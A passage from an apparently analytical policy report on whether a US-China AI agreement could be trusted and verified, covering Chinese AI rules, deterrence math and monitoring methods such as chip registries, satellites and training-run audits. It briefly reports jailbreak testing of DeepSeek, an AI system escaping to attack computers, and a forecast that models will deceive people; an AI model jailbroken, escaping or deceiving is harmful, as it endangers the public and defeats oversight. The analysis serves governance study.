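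Large powers normally seek influence in this way. The United States hosts the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and few people take that as evidence that it breaks treaties. Trump has done little to compete for the same role. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The new organisation would provide evidence about China's reliability if it adopted precise rules that Chinese companies had to follow even to their disadvantage. So far it is mainly evidence that Beijing wants a leading part in writing the rules.

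### What China requires of its own developers

China has regulated AI companies earlier and in more detail than the United States. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on public generative AI services that August. Since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how developers should test a chatbot before registering it. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values". In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last requirement stops developers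 from passing with a model that refuses everything.

There is good evidence that companies obey the political rules. Wang notes that tests of major Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Xi himself. Outsiders ran these tests, so the evidence doesn't depend on regulators' claims. The internet regulator also said in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. Most of the published cases concerned products such as face-swapping tools and unregistered services.

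There is weaker evidence that China makes its developers guard against dangerous uses of AI. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The difference is large, though newer Chinese models may do better and the center belongs to a rival government. Chinese developers had evidently put much more work into political restrictions, which officials enforce, than into safeguards against such misuse.

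Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety promises. In Seoul, Zhipu pledged to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to stop developing a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have kept these promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek a failing grade for safety in July 2025, when the best American company got only a C+. Its grades depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and such disclosure is less customary in China.

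#### Statements of concern and a quiet debate

In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk. It includes Xi's call that month to "forestall loss of control" and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning against reckless competition between countries. It also includes a prediction by the scientist Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety association, that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. MIRI chose statements it found promising and did not compare them with China's conduct, so the collection shows that senior Chinese figures talk about these risks but not what they would give up to reduce them.

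Some of this concern also appears in documents for Chinese readers. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to compare how each country describes AI to its own people, so they left out international declarations. They coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American ones include an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Broad categories such as reliability and transparency also make agreement easier to find.

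Wang, a human rights researcher, warns against taking the calm debate over AI in China as a sign of public consent. In a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. But censors have removed articles critical of AI policy, and after the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang also argues that Beijing treats the party's own security as central to "AI safety".

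An American negotiator who hears a Chinese official endorse AI safety should therefore ask which kind the official means. China also has no independent campaign groups that could press the government to keep an AI promise or publicise a breach, so the leadership faces no opposition from such groups when it adopts a new policy or drops one.

### What being behind does to Beijing's motives

Dodge and Hochberg infer from China's being behind in AI that it wants limits and would break them, while McGuire infers from the same fact that it will resist limits. Trump sounded closer to Dodge and Hochberg after the September summit, when he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

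Dodge and Hochberg's deductions partly concern different agreements. They combine China's motive for wanting a fixed ceiling with its motive for breaking a freeze. If the best Chinese models trail by eight months, a ceiling at today's American level would stop American companies but let Chinese ones legally work for eight more months, until they drew level. A country that was behind would have good reason to want that, and the Chinese government wouldn't need to cheat until it had caught up. If both sides instead had to stop where they were, the American lead would last as long as the agreement. Chinese strategists fear that outcome, and a government could escape it only by cheating or leaving.

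The two accounts predict different conduct.

| Conduct | If Dodge and Hochberg are right | If McGuire is right | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Beijing proposes them and presses for them | Beijing avoids them | No proposal in the published texts |
| American warnings about runaway AI | Beijing welcomes them as grounds for a slowdown | Beijing plays them down | Played down in 2024, echoed by Xi in 2026 |
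| Export controls | A side issue if limits are on offer | A main complaint, because chips are the way to catch up | A main complaint throughout |
| A sudden American advance | More interest in limits | More interest if catching up looks hopeless | A new dialogue after Mythos, but no limits |
| Secret violations | Likely after signing | Likely unless the American lead is large | Untested |

The Geneva meeting fits McGuire's account much better. The American delegation's fear of runaway AI would have given Beijing an opening if it had wanted to slow American developers, but attendees say Chinese officials dismissed that fear. In 2026 Beijing accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which would slow a developer in either country.

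Events since Mythos are harder to interpret. Remler says that many Chinese technologists admired the model "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. If that mood reached the leadership, McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg would all expect more interest in limits. But Washington became willing to talk at the same time, so the dialogue may have resumed more because Washington changed its mind than because Beijing did. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Xiao says shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the American frontier. Beijing still agreed to the incident channel two months later. A government interested only in limiting a rival far ahead of it would have had less reason to agree, though the channel demands so little that it was also easy to accept.

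Some evidence supports Dodge and Hochberg. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions, as Washington now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Trump also told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If Xi did say so, it is unclear whether he meant rules on misuse or limits on the most capable models.

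Fear of accidents would also explain Xi's recent language, even if China had no plan to gain on the United States. Chinese experts still suspect that American offers would preserve the American lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that, after Shenzhen, the trade scholar Cui Fan said Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

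If China proposed a ceiling above its own best models, that would be evidence that Dodge and Hochberg are right about what Beijing wants. If China refused such a ceiling when Washington offered it, that would support McGuire's account. Neither would show whether China would cheat, because China has not yet accepted any limit on AI development that it could break.

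## Whether an AI agreement can be checked without trust

If the United States could detect Chinese violations and punish them, it could sign an agreement with a Chinese government it did not trust. How good the detection has to be depends on what a government would gain by cheating and lose if it were caught.

### A model of cheating

Suppose a government has accepted a limit and is deciding whether to break it secretly. Let G be its gain if nobody finds out, L its loss if someone does, and p the chance of detection. (L and p had other meanings in the first section's formula, which was about whether the United States should sign.) Cheating pays on average when

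(1 − p)G > pL,

so deterrence requires

p > G / (G + L).

If a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent to deter it. Raising the loss to 12 lowers that threshold to 25 per cent, so a heavy penalty can make up for weak inspection.

The government in this calculation has no scruples at all. To give it some, let c be the cost it bears from breaking its word even if nobody finds out. Leaders may dislike lying, or officials may be used to following rules. Deterrence then requires

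p > (G − c) / (G + L).

| Internal cost c, with G = 4 | Detection needed if L = 1 | Detection needed if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 40% | 13% |
| 4 | None | None |

Arguments about China's character are mostly arguments about c. Each unit of c makes up for 20 percentage points in the chance of detection when the penalty for cheating is light, but only about six when it is heavy. A sceptic who assumes c is zero could still accept an agreement with a heavy penalty and a fair chance of detection. If Washington were unlikely to punish cheating, it would have to rely much more on Chinese good faith.

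The model assumes that a government loses its gain when it gets caught, but a country that has already trained a forbidden AI system by then keeps it. If it keeps the whole gain, p must exceed G/L to deter cheating. With a loss of 12, that threshold is 33 per cent, but with a loss of 1, even certain detection would not deter it. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest government faced a 10 per cent risk of the full penalty, the original 25 per cent threshold would rise to about 33 per cent.

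The penalty also depends on other countries being willing to impose it, and the powers that watched Germany break the Treaty of Versailles were not. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. A Chinese company might exceed a cap against Beijing's wishes, as the makers of CFC-11 did when they broke the ozone treaty. Beijing's ability to detect and punish the violation would then matter as much as Washington's.

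### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A government could prove almost conclusively that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but governments rarely agree to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see weaknesses that their own government could exploit. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected side too easy to attack or outcompete. For example, if deterrence needs a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 40 per cent chance would be dangerous, no agreement is possible even if both sides would prefer one.

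A state that is not cheating may still resist inspection because of what inspectors could learn. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because it would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that they would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If China refused to let inspectors into a military data centre, that would likewise be weak evidence of cheating.

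Negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that reveal little beyond what needs to be checked. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access and used a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and revealed little else to the inspectors.

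In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to data centres. He imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint body monitor it. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, the monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its shortages are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

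Both governments would have something to hide. China might not want to reveal how short of good chips it was, much as Britain hid its empty stores, while American companies would worry about exposing their training methods. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which improve monitoring can make agreement harder if they also improve espionage. Daley expects AI to have this effect, because a future model could draw conclusions from old inspection records that nobody could draw when the inspectors collected them.

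He wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the inspected side is complying and let that side check what information left the building. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a determined state. A neutral inspection body might help, but each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it.

### Finding the chips and the buildings

An inspector has to establish that known data centres are being used as their owners say, and that no others exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, points out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If monitors would detect 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent at hidden ones, a cheat would use a hidden site and face a 20 per cent chance of being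 caught.

#### Chips

Counting advanced AI chips could begin at the factory because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could give each chip a number and record every sale.

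Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by having trusted servers send it a coded challenge and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates both the registry and the timing method as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no basic research.

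A registry would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. It would also miss chips from Chinese factories unless Beijing let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not whether Beijing would accept this.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but they think about a million could remain unaccounted for. That sets a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a secret government programme might leave some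 trace, since even classified projects probably buy their chips through traceable channels at some point.

#### Buildings and electricity

Large data centres give off so much heat that they need cooling equipment satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size would have cooling towers out of proportion to its small building. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 would fit inside a shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one open study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

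Electricity records have a similar limit and don't show what a site is doing. Ansari notes that climate simulations can look like AI training, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A government could also generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of reactors on some aircraft carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that large would be hard to hide, but they don't rule it out.

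Chip efficiency is also increasing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now would have about four times the computing power of one built today, so more computing could go undetected by satellites.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they need evidence of what it ran. One proposal is for the developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false and the inspectors repeated 50 of them, they would find at least one with a probability of

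1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The method needs a computer that both sides trust, and researchers are still working out how to stop a developer from preparing false records that pass the test. It also works only on runs the developer declares.

Software can distinguish AI training from other work by how each uses power, memory and network connections. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 per cent, but the operators were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address the problem of undeclared sites.

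A meter built into each chip would be harder to evade. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. Ansari reports an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The methods a treaty most needs are the least mature of the 20 he reviews.

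Inspectors can visit a data centre today if its owner lets them in. They can count machines, examine the wiring and confirm that equipment is off, but they can't see what happens after they leave. If monitoring fails, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could power down their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be very expensive because the chips would bring in no revenue while they were off.

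Insiders can expose both hidden sites and false records. Suppose each person who knew about a forbidden run had a 1 per cent chance of telling foreigners. If 200 people knew, the chance that at least one would tell is 87 per cent; if 20 knew, it is 18 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, which fear of punishment might prevent. Baker and colleagues include whistle-blower programmes and interviews among their six layers of verification, alongside intelligence work and three kinds of technical monitoring. The programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Informants would be at particular risk in China, because the government can ban them from leaving the country.

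| Check | What it can detect | What escapes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location tests | Chips missing from where they should be | Smuggled, older or undeclared domestic chips | Proposed; trade records already in use |
| Satellites and power use | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites, and the purpose of any site | Researchers use them; little open testing against concealment |
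| Records of training runs | False accounts of declared runs | Undeclared runs | Parts tested with cooperative operators |
| On-site inspection | Numbers of chips, wiring, idle machines | Work between visits and unknown sites | In use for nuclear and chemical treaties, proposed for AI |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Small, loyal teams | In use in other fields, proposed for an AI agreement |

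Several weak checks together can be more likely to catch a violation than any one of them alone. A violation that had to get past three independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching it, would have a 66 per cent chance of being caught. But the checks have to cover the same route to a violation, so three good checks on declared data centres would not help expose a hidden one.

### Matching the checks to the agreement

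A hotline needs hardly any of this verification. If an AI system escapes from one country and attacks computers in another, the victims can check the other government's account against their own records. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was answering. Neither method would reveal an accident that a government contained at home and decided not to report.

A rule on military use of AI is much harder to check. Inspectors would have no physical signal, like the neutrons from an SS-20 missile, to show whether an officer approved a target or a machine chose it. Baker and colleagues suggest that some military limits could be written as rules on training data, but they warn that narrow military tasks may need only small models, which monitoring designed for large computing clusters would miss. Foreign governments would have to rely mainly on intelligence, observation of exercises and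 information that emerged after an incident.

How much that matters depends on the weapon. Letting a machine decide on nuclear launch offers so little advantage that a 4 per cent chance of detection would deter it, if the gain from cheating is 0.5 and the loss from being caught is 12. In a war over Taiwan, faster drones might be very useful, and the usual penalties would do little to deter a government already fighting the United States. A promise about conventional weapons would therefore be hardest to enforce in wartime, when it is meant to apply.

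#### Where to set a training cap

For a training cap, the level of the cap largely decides whether outsiders could check it. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would forbid runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time a hidden cluster would need to reach each cap follows from

time = cap / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second).

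| Cap | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A violator would need nearly 100,000 chips to exceed the highest cap within a year, and a site that large would be difficult to hide. But exceeding the lowest cap would take only about a thousand chips running for a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on 2,048 chips, which would have exceeded the lowest cap at a site well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

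A high cap gets less useful over time. If training methods keep becoming three times as productive each year, negotiators would have to cut the cap to a third each year to hold capability steady. A cap of 10²⁷ would fall to 10²⁵ in

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

An agreement could therefore start out fairly easy to check and become very hard to check within one or two presidential terms.

Daley's declaration rule would require less. Governments could train whatever they liked as long as they declared large training runs in advance, so a government that cheated would gain only surprise. Weaker monitoring would therefore be acceptable, but the rule would not stop a dangerous run that both sides knew about.

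### The case against verification

Critics of AI arms control think these methods cannot work. Dodge and Hochberg, in the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. A commercial data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study the same difficulty across many technologies. According to Daley's summary, limits are easier to check when outsiders can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not part of ordinary industry. Missile silos meet both conditions, but biotechnology meets neither, because the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

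A trained model is a file, so a government can copy it before inspectors arrive. A laboratory could also improve its models while staying under a cap on training compute, by distilling a stronger model, improving an existing one in small steps, or using more compute each time the model answers a question. Someone could train a model in secret at a site too small to notice. A violator might gain an advantage within months, before the other government had confirmed the violation, let alone agreed on a response.

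Dodge and Hochberg add that a treaty can leave the side that complies knowing less, because it stops working on the forbidden technology while a cheat keeps learning about it. They also think smuggling shows how badly governments enforce existing limits on hardware. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese organisations have also tried to rent such chips through foreign cloud services.

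The R Street Institute argues that the Washington Naval Treaty did harm even without secret cheating. The signatories designed their fleets around its limits for about a decade, so when Japan left, the others had navies shaped by rules Japan no longer followed.

#### Replies

The critics are right about small models, which no supporter has a good way to monitor. Their argument is weaker for the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools by taking advantage of how few companies make them. Having so few suppliers would also help inspectors count chips. Denial is easier than inspection because the United States and its allies can do it without China's permission, but Dodge and Hochberg's policy still implies that hardware is easier to control than they acknowledge when they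 discuss treaties.

A cheat who copied a model would still need many chips to serve millions of users or run a huge number of agents, and inspectors might notice them. But Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale. The best protection is to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes. Daley proposes continuous records during training, quick inspections when something looks wrong, and penalties that start small so that governments will use them. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hidden run each month, they would have a 47 per cent chance of noticing it within six months. That might be enough to deter cheating, but only if the penalty were heavy.

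Coe and Vaynman draw a more favourable lesson from the naval treaties. The great powers limited large warships without any inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and reporters could see them under construction. The treaties held back spending on those ships for over a decade. Governments never agreed similar limits on aircraft, since factories making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Like a battleship, a 100,000-chip data centre is easy to see and takes a long time to build, but its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work very quickly, as with an aircraft factory.

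The same flexibility makes an open withdrawal like Japan's less dangerous for the United States. American companies would keep their data centres under a cap and use them to serve customers. If China withdrew, they could start a large training run much sooner than a navy in the 1930s could build a new battleship, and with several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. They would still have lost some research time, as Dodge and Hochberg warn. A secret violation would be more dangerous, because the Americans wouldn't know they needed to restart.

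Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Someone who opposes an AI agreement for other reasons can always find one more way to cheat and demand protection against it, and supporters can just as easily dismiss a real weakness as unlikely to be exploited. The two countries could run joint tests before negotiations begin, with one team trying to evade detection and another trying to catch it, to give both sides better estimates of how often cheating would be detected.

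### Whether a larger American lead would help

McGuire expects a wider American lead to raise both p and L in the model, because better American AI models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

McGuire's claim about penalties is reasonable, but it leaves out the gain from cheating. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of that gain to the loss from being caught. If both are 4, it is 50 per cent. If a larger American lead doubles the loss to 8, it falls to 33 per cent, but if the gain also doubles, it returns to 50. Chinese leaders who felt in danger from American AI would have more reason to cheat. On the other hand, a single secret run on a few thousand chips might do little to close a two-year gap, which would make cheating less attractive. McGuire doesn't discuss either effect, and nobody has measured them.

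Better American models might find hidden sites by comparing satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages, but they couldn't detect anything that left no trace in these sources. Export controls meant to widen the American lead would leave China with fewer chips to hide, but a larger share of them would be smuggled or made at home, and foreign sales records would miss those.

A larger American lead would also make inspection more threatening to China, because the United States could do more with whatever its inspectors learned. Sanctions, air strikes and overwhelming American superiority led Iraq to suspend its weapons programmes, but not to accept the inspections that could have proved this, and the United States invaded in 2003. China is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, so Washington could not threaten it in the same way, but Chinese leaders might also judge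 inspections too dangerous to accept.

The United States might also lose interest in an agreement as its lead grew. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a related conflict, in which both sides would benefit from an agreement but each wants the best possible terms. McGuire's plan assumes that Washington would accept at least modest limits on its own AI when its lead was greatest and Beijing had little to offer in return.

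Bargaining strength can still be useful. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including the pursuit of advantage. In the 1990s, China reduced its nuclear exports mainly in return for access to American reactor technology, which it could lose if it went back to its old conduct.

Losing a benefit counts towards L just as a new punishment does. Under McGuire's plan, the United States would already have cut off China's access to advanced chips, so it could no longer threaten to do that if China cheated. It could instead allow limited chip sales for as long as China complied. McGuire rejects looser controls because they would help China catch up. They would also give inspectors more chips to track. Washington would have to decide whether giving China a stronger reason to comply was worth making it easier for China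 to cheat.
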